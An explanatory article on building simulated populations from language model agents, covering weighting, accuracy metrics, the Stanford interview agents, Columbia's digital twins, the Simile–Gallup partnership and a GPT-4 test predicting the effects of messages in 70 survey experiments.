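# Simulating populations with language model agents to test policies and public messages

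## How a simulated population is built and what a government can ask of it

A simulated population is a set of language model agents meant to represent the members of a real population, such as the adults of a country or the voters of a district. Each agent simulates one person. A language model receives a description of that person, called a persona, and responds or acts as the person might. Researchers use simulated populations to pilot surveys and experiments. Companies offer them to governments, parties and public agencies that want to know how the public would react to a new tax or a vaccination campaign before they commit to it. The sponsor is the body that commissions a simulation and acts on its results. The computer scientist Ben Recht wrote in *Frontiers in Making up People* (October 2026) that the field had hundreds of research papers and several startups, and that he was puzzled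 that anyone thinks it is a good idea.

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing, and it generates text by repeatedly picking a likely continuation and adding it to the end. The probabilities depend on the preceding text. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while the opposite is true after "Can you eat". Personas rely on the same dependence. A few sentences about an elderly rural churchgoer change the probabilities of the names that could follow "I voted for".

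### From a population frame to a percentage

The builder starts with a frame, a list or table showing who is in the population and in what proportions. The frame can come from census records or from the respondents to an existing survey. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of how much personal detail synthetic respondents receive, uses 1,000 members of a Pew Research Center panel and 1,513 respondents to an international social survey. It takes alternative profiles from the American Community Survey and from synthetic personas generated to match US census distributions.

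The next step is to write the personas. In that audit, each record has 15 demographic fields, and the model also sees eight of the respondent's answers to other questions. Many studies give the model much less. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are wary of the common practice of stating a few traits outright, as in "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man". Such a line may steer the model towards writing by people of that description, but also towards writing about ethnicity or gender, and it can lead it to stereotype. Names and places can imply the same traits less directly. Richer personas include a long interview, as with the Stanford agents built from interviews with 1,052 Americans. An agent built from data about one real person is called a digital twin.

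The builder then adds the survey question, the message or the news of an event, and gets a result in one of three ways. The builder can have each agent answer once and count the answers, or record the probability that the model assigns to each option without sampling. The builder can also describe a group in the prompt, instead of individuals, and ask what percentage of it would choose each answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, used probabilities for base models, which have only learned to continue text. It used stated percentages for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, because the percentages were consistently closer to the human data.

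The last step is to weight the results and add them up. Suppose a city is considering charging cars to enter its centre, and its officials divide the adult population into four cells. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Population cell | Share of adults | Support among agents | Share × support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, inner city | 20% | 70% | 14.00 |
| Under 45, suburbs | 25% | 45% | 11.25 |
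| 45 and over, inner city | 20% | 55% | 11.00 |
| 45 and over, suburbs | 35% | 30% | 10.50 |
| All adults | 100% | | 46.75% |

The plain average of the four support rates is 50 percent, so without the weights the simulated city would appear tied when it actually leans against the charge. Real systems use many more cells. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) simulates consumer confidence with a system called ConsumerSim, which divides the population by type of residence, age, income and racial or ethnic identity. ConsumerSim can include extra personas from rare groups, since the weights restore the true proportions afterwards. Within each cell, it blends the agents' answers with a baseline frequency to keep a handful of agents from producing an extreme result.

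Weighting corrects only the make-up of the sample. If the model simulates older suburbanites inaccurately, weighting them to their correct census share does not reduce the error in their answers, and the total will include it.

### Opinion, effect and interaction

Sponsors can put three quite different questions to such a population, and a good record on one is weak evidence about the others.

The simplest question a government can ask is what people think now. The 46.75 percent in the table answers a question of this kind, and a survey of real residents with the same wording can check it. That survey should take place after the model's training data ends, so that the comparison is an out-of-sample test, meaning one on outcomes the model cannot have seen. Otherwise the model may be repeating published results. Elections provide another check, but Recht points out that a count of ballots is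 a hard number that someone can forecast, while "the percentage who support X today" is a fuzzier quantity that depends partly on how pollsters ask about it. He considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic dispute is about measurement. The economist Steve Bickley notes that a conventional survey collects answers from people living in a society at a particular moment, whereas a synthetic sample draws on patterns in training data. This difference may matter most for new issues and fast-moving events, which are often what governments worry about most.

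A sponsor may instead want to know how much a message or policy would change opinion or behaviour. This is the treatment effect, the average change in an outcome compared with not receiving the message or policy. The builder estimates it by running the agents with and without the message and subtracting one result from the other. The estimate can be checked against a randomised experiment with real people. A simulation can be accurate about the level of opinion but wrong about the effect, or the other way round. Suppose a leaflet really raises support for the charge from 47 to 50 percent. A model that gives 55 and 58 is eight points too high on opinion but exactly right on the effect. A model that gives 47 and 53 is right about opinion without the leaflet but doubles the effect. That error doesn't matter to an official choosing between two leaflets, as long as the model still ranks the better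 one first, but it does matter to an official deciding whether any leaflet is worth the money. Most such experiments also record only what people say just after reading something. To learn whether people would leave the car at home, the city needs a trial of the charge, or figures from a place that has introduced one.

A government can also ask what happens when people react to one another, for example when drivers watch whether their neighbours pay, residents argue online, or shops lobby. The agents must then see and respond to each other's actions, which makes the simulation an agent-based model, in which group outcomes emerge from individual behaviour. Checking it requires records of groups over time, such as repeated laboratory games, the spread of a rumour through a real network, or traffic in the weeks after a road closure. Such records are scarcer than surveys, and a city usually has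 only one history to compare with the simulation.

The evidence so far on interaction between agents is discouraging. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had eleven models play a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Eight models contributed about as much as people do in the opening round, but none matched the human groups by the end. Swapping the order in which the instructions listed two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 points. He concludes that present agent societies can support only exploratory claims. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) also treats simulations with interaction as a separate class. It holds that the amount of checking needed depends on the use, so an exploratory finding needs reruns with other prompts,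 random seeds and models, while a claim about a policy needs wider coverage and greater precision.

### Scoring a simulation

Suppose the city now surveys its real residents and finds support of 60, 50, 50 and 35 percent in the four cells. The weighted total is 46.75 percent, exactly the same as in the simulation. But the agents were wrong in every cell, by ten points in one and five in each of the others, and the totals matched because the positive and negative errors cancelled out. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement on totals does not establish that a simulation preserves individual answers, relationships within subgroups or the conclusions a researcher would draw.

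Root-mean-square error catches what the total hides. Square each error, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √[(10² + 5² + 5² + 5²) / 4] ≈ 6.6 points.

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the four cells it is very high, at 0.96. But correlation stays the same if every number in one set is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive factor, so it doesn't show that these agents exaggerate the city's divisions. Their most and least favourable cells are 40 points apart, against 25 among real residents. An official relying on the simulation would expect the gap between the inner city and the suburbs to be about twice its real size.

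Individual accuracy is the share of people whose own answer the matching agent reproduces. It suits digital twins, but a simulation that erases the minority view can score higher than one that preserves it. In a cell where 60 percent of residents support the charge, agents that all say yes match 60 percent of them. Agents that each say yes with 60 percent probability, regardless of their resident's answer, match only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

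Distances between distributions address that problem by measuring distributional fidelity, which is how closely a simulated population reproduces the spread of real answers and not only the average. The simplest is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages. If residents divide 60, 30 and 10 percent between support, neutrality and opposition, and the agents divide 80, 15 and 5, the distance is (20 + 15 + 5) / 2 = 20 points. Wasserstein distance, a common alternative, also accounts for how far along a scale the answers would have to move, so mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" adds less to the distance than mistaking it for "strongly disagree".

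Hu and colleagues turn total variation distance into a score. For one question it is

S = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from even split to people),

where the even split gives every option the same percentage. An even split is about 26.7 points from the residents in the example, so the agents would score 25. (The benchmark itself averages the lower distance over a whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.) The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than the even split. These were models of early 2025 and before, and larger ones did better, so the figure is a floor for later systems. More telling is a pattern within it: instruction tuning improved results on questions where people mostly agree and harmed them where people are divided. Contested policies fall in the second group.

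Some studies use a much weaker test of whether an effect has the same direction in people and in the model. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a rerun of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the same models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people, which researchers would have missed if they had checked only the successes.

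Hullman and colleagues object to a common line of reasoning, in which researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it alone in a related one. Nothing in that procedure rules out a systematic bias in the new setting. Their preferred remedy for research that must support firm conclusions is calibration, which adjusts the simulation's output to data from real people. The sponsor asks the question of a small real sample, compares each answer with the model's prediction for that person, and shifts the simulated total by the average gap. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) works this out for repeated opinion surveys. With N agents and n separate real respondents, the uncertainty of the corrected total has two parts:

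variance = (variance of predictions) / N + (variance of prediction errors) / n.

Agents cost little to run, so N can be large enough to make the left-hand part negligible. The other part depends on how well the model predicts people's answers. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, 400 respondents without the model's predictions give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the predictions reduce the unexplained standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.4, the standard error falls to 2 points, as if the city had interviewed 625 people. If the predictions are poor, the gain disappears, but the real sample still guards against bias, provided that it represents the population.

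### Earlier simulated electorates

Simulated electorates are much older than language models. In 1959 the political consultant Ed Greenfield and a group of social scientists founded the Simulmatics Corporation, which built a computer model of the American electorate for the 1960 presidential election. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led the research. *Computer applications in political science*, Janda's 1967 survey of the field, reports that Pool's team took about fifty national surveys from 1952 to 1958 and sorted voters into 480 types by seven variables. Late in the summer of 1960 they simulated what would happen if John F. Kennedy openly confronted the issue of his Catholicism. The computer applied assumed shifts to each type, according to its party and religion. The results correlated 0.82 with Kennedy's actual vote months later. *Election Simulation* (1965), a review of the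 project, also discusses root-mean-square error and how both measures change when states are weighted by their electoral votes.

Greenfield and Pool wanted to find where a message would help a candidate. In a passage by the historian Jill Lepore, reprinted in Bunk's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, they imagine testing a strong civil rights speech. Their model might show a loss of 2 to 3 percent in several Southern states that the candidate would carry anyway, and a gain of half a percent in a crucial Northern one. The company later claimed some credit for Kennedy's victory, but the Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN* calls the effect overstated. *The People Machine* (Spicer, 2020) recounts that the response was almost uniformly hostile when the public learned of the project after the election. Simulmatics then relied largely on Defense Department contracts, including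 counterinsurgency work in Vietnam, and closed in 1971.

Intelligence officers had similar hopes. *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, a 1962 article by Orrin Clotworthy in the CIA's in-house journal, proposed to "bypass the voter himself" and predict elections from measurable causes in countries where the agency could not run honest polls. Clotworthy reasoned that one person behaves as erratically as a gas molecule, but that in a crowd many of these erratic behaviours cancel out. The estimates could be checked regularly against real election results. He also imagined that, perhaps by 2000, analysts could present hypothetical events to a leader's "stand-in brain", an electronic store of his experiences and reactions. He suggested keeping American discoveries about mass behaviour secret so that only the United States could exploit them.

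Simulmatics' voter types did not influence one another. By 1966 two doctoral students, Michael Shapiro and Cleo Cherryholmes, had built a simulation of the House of Representatives in which undecided members "talked" to colleagues, more often to those from their own party, region or committee. Janda reports that it predicted 85 percent of individual votes correctly. In Thomas Schelling's models of segregation, from the early 1970s, simulated households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Sharply divided districts can emerge even if every household would have accepted a mixed one.

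Rule-based agent models of this kind multiplied in the 1990s and stalled after 2010. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, attribute the stall to the models' weak grounding in evidence. Modellers often chose rules because they seemed sensible, and several sets of rules could produce the same pattern. Schelling's model, for example, could generate segregation without including discriminatory lending or housing policy. Language models replace these crude rules with behaviour that looks far more human, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that they may make simulations harder to check, because it is hard to trace why a model gives a particular output and the model may repeat events from its training data when it appears to generate new ones.

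Argyle and colleagues brought language models to the older Simulmatics problem, the electorate without interaction. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Their term "silicon sampling" describes the weighting logic of the four-cell example. The people whose writing fills the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so the researchers take the backstories B from a survey and use the model only for the vote V given a backstory:

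P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B).

The method works only if the model's P(V | B) is accurate. Argyle and colleagues called this property "algorithmic fidelity", which they defined as the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real groups of people. They set four criteria: readers cannot tell the model's responses from human ones, readers can infer the persona from the response, the response follows naturally from the persona, and the answers show the same patterns of association as human data. They set no numerical thresholds, but asked for repeated support across datasets and groups.

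For the vote test, the backstories gave up to ten facts, among them race, age, church attendance, ideology and party.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey respondents | Individual votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

Individual agreement rose with each election, but the error in the total grew from 1.3 to 6 points. The largest error came in 2020, the only one of the three elections held after GPT-3's training data ended. Much of the individual agreement also depends on knowing the voter's party. The model matched 97 percent of strong partisans' votes in every year, which is easy when the backstory names the party. It matched only 53 to 62 percent of votes among pure independents, whom campaigns would particularly like to understand, and that is little better than chance.

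Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-3 list words to describe Democrats and Republicans. A group of 2,873 human judges thought people had written 61.2 percent of its lists, compared with 61.7 percent of the lists that people did write. In another test, the researchers gave the model a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and had it supply the twelfth. Pairs of answers were about as strongly associated as in the survey itself. The three studies were good evidence that one model could reproduce the patterns of opinion of many distinct groups in American politics in the 2010s. None of them measured treatment effects, so they were not evidence about those. Argyle and colleagues warned that models that simulate groups this faithfully could help someone target particular groups with misinformation, manipulation or fraud.

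## Agents built from interviews with 1,052 Americans

Argyle and colleagues described each voter to GPT-3 in about ten facts. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried a much richer persona, the transcript of a two-hour interview with the person the agent represents. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, released in November 2024, reported that the agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In late 2026 the team revised the study with a newer model and stricter checks, and retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The main survey result held up, but an earlier claim about racial bias did not.

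### From a two-hour interview to an agent

A survey firm recruited adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round and 1,052 of them completed the second. Participants earned $60 for the first round and $30 for the second, plus any winnings from the games. The sample missed some of the quotas. Only 2.3 percent had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6 percent, and 35 percent were Democrats, against a target of 27 percent.

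The interviewer was an AI system that spoke aloud and introduced itself as Isabella. It followed a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, an earlier national interview study. Park and colleagues used a script by outside researchers so that they could not slant the questions towards their own tests. The interview began with the participant's life story, allowing about ten minutes for the answer, and moved on to family, work, health, money, religion, policing and politics. After each reply, a language model chose either a follow-up or the next scripted question. On average, an interview included 82 follow-ups, and the participant spoke about 6,500 words.

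Turning a transcript into an agent requires no training. The researchers' software gives the model a prompt containing the whole transcript, an instruction to answer as this person would, and up to four survey questions with their answer options. It then records the options the model picks. The 2024 version used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also received notes on each transcript, written by a model from the viewpoint of various social sciences, and reasoned through every option before choosing. The revision uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and drops the notes, which no longer made a difference.

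After the interview, participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American attitudes, and filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published social science experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

### Where the 85 percent comes from

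People don't always agree with themselves. In the original analysis, participants repeated their General Social Survey answers 81.25 percent of the time after two weeks, while the agents matched their first-round answers 68.85 percent of the time. The headline figure divides one by the other:

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85.

The division has a sensible purpose, to avoid penalizing an agent when the person it simulates answers inconsistently. But 27 of the survey questions were nearly identical to questions in the interview, including marital status and party identification, so the agent could look up the answer. The revision removes these questions. On the remaining 150, GPT-4o's interview agents match 65.6 percent of people's answers, and people match 79.5 percent of their own. The ratio falls slightly, to 0.83.

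| What the agent received | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 relative to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five demographic and political facts | 56.2% | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| The person's short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| The person's other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Interview transcript | 65.6% | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Transcript and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 0.92 |

(Park and colleagues average each person's own ratio, so the last column can differ by a point from a division of the totals.)

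These ratios are less impressive when compared with a guess that uses no information about the individual. Choosing the sample's most common answer to every question is right 59.3 percent of the time, which is 0.75 of the retest figure. GPT-4o's demographic agents did worse than that, and the Opus 5.5 ones did barely better. The interview therefore adds about 10 points of accuracy over this baseline with the newer model, and 6 with the older one. This is a real gain on ordinary survey questions, but far smaller than "85 percent" suggests.

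The retest is also not a true upper limit on an agent's accuracy. Suppose a person's answer to a yes-or-no question varies at random and is yes nine times in ten. Two of that person's answers agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but an agent that always answers yes matches 90 percent of them, for a ratio of 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82). A ratio of 0.85 therefore does not mean that an agent has captured 85 percent of what is predictable about a person.

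Part of the gain comes from answers that people gave in passing. Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and judged that they stated the answer to about 10 percent of the scored questions and implied it for another 31 percent. For questions about political attitudes and votes, it judged that the transcripts stated or implied the answer to only 26 percent. Transcript length had little effect on accuracy, which fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript.

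They also trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. It reached 72.6 percent, level with the best Opus 5.5 agents. With only 200 such answers, it reached 69.8 percent, level with the interview agents. The main advantage of agents is therefore on questions that nobody has yet asked real people.

### Differences between groups

A demographic persona can lead the model to answer for the group rather than the person. With Opus 5.5, demographic agents matched a generic agent, which knew nothing about the person, 75 percent of the time, but matched the person they represented only 61 percent of the time. Agents given both the person's interview and their survey answers matched the generic agent 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent of the time.

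The 2024 version also measured whether agents were less accurate for some groups than for others. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that interview agents were less biased than the alternatives. Joon Sung Park, the lead researcher, said that with interviews "the language models don't resort to making race-based generalizations as often".

The newer results support this only in part. Across seven groups from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, the accuracy gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups was 7.9 points for demographic agents, 6.9 for interview agents and 5.2 for agents with both sources. The difference between 7.9 and 6.9 could be chance. Across racial groups, the gap was larger for interview agents (3.6 points) than for demographic agents (1.8). Participants' own consistency differed by 3.7 points between racial groups, which may partly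 explain the agents' gap. Still, a sponsor can't assume that interviews will make accuracy more equal across races.

Richer personas helped more with the correlation between attitudes and political ideology. Among real participants, this correlation averaged 0.26. Among demographic agents it was 0.57, which makes the public look far more divided along ideological lines than it is. Using interview and survey data together lowered it to 0.38, which is still considerably too high.

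### Games, experiments and untested ground

The economic games were the study's closest measure of behaviour, because participants' choices could cost them money. In the dictator game, for example, a person decides how much of $5 to give to a stranger. The interviews did not improve predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for demographic agents, 0.29 for agents with both sources, and 0.28 when predicting the sample average for everyone. Park and colleagues attribute this to "hyper-rationality", the agents' tendency to maximise earnings more than people do. They suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.

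Five experiments tested treatment effects. In one, some participants recalled stepping into a conflict between friends, others recalled staying out, and both groups rated how beneficial it was to intervene. The groups' ratings differed by 0.90 standard deviations among people and 5.18 among agents with both sources. Across the five experiments, these agents overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9, and demographic agents by 8.2. The better agents ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments are too few to establish much. For the four experiments with a clear human effect, a researcher who relied on the interview agents' estimates would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition, while the real effects require 21 to 145.

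The study did not test how agents would respond to events after the interviews. Participants answered established questions, all within about two months in the summer of 2024. The researchers did not track what participants did outside the study, or compare the agents' reactions to an actual policy with those of the people it affected. All participants were in the United States and took part in English. For a city considering a congestion charge, the study is evidence that agents can fill in residents' missing answers on familiar topics, but not that they can predict who would drive less.

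### Nineteen new studies at Columbia

Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and others in a group based at Columbia University asked over 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions, in four sessions that took about two and a half hours in all. They released the answers as *Twin-2K-500* (2025). Digital twins built from the data reproduced most of the experimental effects found in people. But in an experiment on sunk costs, the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it, the twins showed the opposite effect.

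In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They preregistered 164 outcomes. In all, 1,784 people took part, most in several studies. Each person's twin, which was GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt, answered the same questions.

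Accuracy here is one minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its person answers 5 is off by one point out of a range of six, so it scores 0.83.

| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

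The hundreds of extra answers did not measurably improve accuracy over demographics alone. They did improve the twins' predictions of how people differ from one another, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of that variation. Correlations were even lower for political outcomes. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best set-up reached a correlation of 0.23.

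The twins were not much better at predicting averages, which matter more to most sponsors. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a survey of ten people. Some of the errors would also make government policies look more popular than they are. Twins were more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare than the people they were modelled on, and more favourable to regulating fees in the marketplace. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did.

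### Why the two results look so different

Much of the contrast comes from how each group calculated its correlations. Park and colleagues correlate an agent's answers with its person's across questions, one person at a time. If everyone in a city rates the libraries 6 or 7 out of 7 and parking fines 1 or 2, an agent that answers 6 and 1 for every resident will correlate almost perfectly with each person, even though its answers don't show who likes the libraries more. Peng and colleagues correlate across people, one question at a time, so this agent would fail their test completely because its answers don't vary between residents.

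The supplement to the revised Stanford study gives both calculations for the same Opus 5.5 interview agents. For personality traits, the correlation is 0.83 within each person and 0.56 across people. For the economic games, it is 0.48 within each person and 0.11 across people, which is below the Columbia average.

But the method of calculation can't explain the whole difference, since 0.56 is still well above 0.20. How closely the information given to the model relates to what it must predict probably matters a great deal. Stanford's interviews covered politics, religion and work, and so does the General Social Survey. Columbia's new studies often covered topics, such as a specific job or news article, that were far from the original 500 questions. Columbia's demographic agents were also harder to beat because they were given 14 facts about each person, including income, education and religious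 attendance, while Stanford's were given only five.

Familiar tests may also make the agents look more accurate than they are. Peng and colleagues tested the twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new one, probably because the model's training data described the classic one. An agency validating a simulation therefore needs questions written for the purpose, as many of Columbia's were.

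### Simile and Gallup

Park founded a company, Simile, with two of his co-authors, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein. A fourth author, Robb Willer, holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. Simile can't sell the 1,052 agents, because the participants consented only to academic use. Park told Stanford HAI that an agent is like a person's genomic data, and that the person it represents should control it.

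Simile, one of several vendors of simulated people, aims to do more than fill in surveys. Its launch statement, *The Simulation Company*, describes its product as "the first AI simulation of society, populated by agents based on real humans". The stated purpose is to let decision-makers preview the effects of products and policies. Elsewhere Simile says it is building a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation". Bernstein had been more cautious in a 2025 paper with Anthis and colleagues, in which they called results to date limited and recommended simulations for pilot and exploratory studies. Simile raised $100 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Index. The newsletter Applied Intelligence reported in August 2026 that Simile had raised another $200 million, and that a second model scores its confidence in each answer.

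The polling company Gallup is now testing the method. Gallup researchers Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of the company's national panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Gallup recruits this panel by random sampling, which avoids some of the problems with Stanford's volunteers. Simile's method turns the interviews and survey answers into agents, and Gallup compares the agents' answers with the panel's.

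The validation plan addresses several gaps in the Stanford study. Marlar and Ritter want to measure how quickly accuracy declines as questions move away from the interview topics, and how quickly agents go out of date as the world changes. They also plan to check demographic subgroups and different question formats. So far they report only that the distribution of simulated answers was close enough to justify further work for the general population, especially on topics close to the interviews. They give no figures, and Gallup does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. The Pew Research Center, by contrast, published its own test of digital twins in September.

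Gallup is Simile's partner, though it describes its validation as independent. The two are developing more sets of agents together, and Simile's website invites customers to sign up for a joint waiting list. Gallup has ruled out using simulated answers for its published population estimates or to replace interviews in its long-running surveys. It thinks they could help test draft questions and explore how groups might react to something new before a full survey.

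## Predicting which messages will persuade: a test on 70 survey experiments

The Stanford interview study included only five experiments, too few to establish whether simulated people respond to a message as real people do. One of its co-authors, Robb Willer, had already worked on a much larger test. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate the results of 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. A later version, with Ashokkumar as lead author and almost 120,000 participants, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

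### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

All 70 experiments used nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered them by filing their plans before collecting data. This makes it harder to report only the messages that worked, so a model can't do well by assuming that every message succeeds. In a typical survey experiment, one group reads a short text, another reads a different text or none, and both answer the same question.

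For each experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 a short description of a hypothetical respondent, the text that people in one condition saw, and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how that person would answer. They repeated this for many respondents and several wordings of the prompt, averaged the answers in each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The hypothetical respondents don't represent particular participants, so the method needs no interviews or personal records.

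GPT-4's training data might have included results from some of the experiments, which the model could simply have repeated. Hewitt and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that were unpublished when the training data ended. The correlation for these studies was 0.90, so memorization can't explain the result. Stanford's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* (2025) quotes Hewitt as saying that many people would have expected the model to fail on new experiments. He added that later models are harder to vet because their training data covers more studies and some of the models can search the web.

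Bickley reports that the simulation matched or beat human forecasters and that, in the *Nature* version, combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found much the same in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

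### What the 0.91 means

Hewitt and colleagues also give an adjusted figure of 0.91, which secondary accounts describe in different ways. Anthis and colleagues write that GPT-4 predicted "91% of the variation" in treatment effects. But 0.91 is a correlation, and the share of variation explained is its square:

0.91² ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent.

Without the adjustment, the share is 72 percent (0.85²).

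The adjustment from 0.85 to 0.91 allows for chance in the human results. An experiment with a few hundred people per condition measures an effect with some error, so even a perfect forecast would not match the published numbers exactly. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the measurements' reliability, which is the share of their variation that is not noise. Under this formula, the adjustment implies a reliability of about 0.87, since 0.85 / √0.87 ≈ 0.91. The adjusted figure estimates how well GPT-4 predicts the true effects rather than the measured ones.

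A sponsor might prefer to know how often the model would pick the better of two messages. If the predictions and effects both follow a bell curve, the chance of putting a random pair in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π,

which is 86 percent for a correlation r of 0.91. At a correlation of 0.4, it is only 63 percent.

The archive probably makes this choice look easier than it would be for a real campaign. Its 476 effects come from experiments on many subjects, and some of the correlation comes from telling experiments with large effects apart from those with small ones. A health agency comparing ten vaccination leaflets has to distinguish messages that may work about equally well. If the effects of those leaflets varied half as much as those in the archive, and the model's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.91 to 0.74 and the share of pairs in the right order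 from 86 to 76 percent.

Hewitt and colleagues came closer to testing that situation with another 346 effects from nine megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions on the same outcome. Predictions were less accurate for the megastudies than for the main archive, and less accurate for field experiments than for surveys.

### Three leaflets in the right order

GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Bickley reports that its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't detect this overestimate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the city with the congestion charge has three leaflets, and 45 percent of residents support the charge before reading any of them.

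| Leaflet | Real effect | Simulated effect | Simulated effect, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 1 point | 2.5 points | 1.25 points |
| Faster buses | 2 points | 4.5 points | 2.25 points |
| Exemptions for carers | 4 points | 8.5 points | 4.25 points |

The correlation between the real and simulated effects is exactly 1, so the city would be right to choose the leaflet about exemptions. But it would expect support for the charge to reach 53.5 percent, when the leaflet would really bring it to 49 percent, short of a majority.

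By the usual formula, these simulated effects explain 100 percent of the variation, but their root-mean-square error is 3.1 points. Guessing the average real effect for all three leaflets would give an error of 1.2 points. The formula assumes that someone first rescales the predictions to fit the real results as closely as possible. The 83 percent figure for GPT-4 depends on the same assumption.

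Halving the predictions would almost fix this example, but the city would need real experiments to know that. The right correction also varies between simulations. The Stanford agents with both interviews and survey answers overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9, and *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 2 to 10 for earlier work. The number of participants a real trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a city that expects twice the true effect will recruit a quarter of the people it needs.

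Several things could inflate the effects. An agent processes the whole message, while a survey participant may skim it. Developers also train chat models to be agreeable and follow instructions. Anthis and colleagues describe a trust game in which GPT-4, unlike human players, became more trusting when told "you need to trust the other player". Such a model may also go along with a persuasive text. When researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers, too little variation among the agents inflates it further. If simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, a correct difference in points becomes an effect twice the correct size.

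### Groups, countries and behaviour

According to Bickley, the predictions in the *Nature* version were broadly accurate across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy in favour of white and Republican samples.

The other is whether a model can predict that a message will work better on some people than on others. A campaign needs to know this before it sends different messages to different voters. Models have a weaker record on this. The rerun of 156 published experiments, which reproduced up to 81 percent of main effects, also covered interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) puts the success rate for interactions at 46 to 63 percent.

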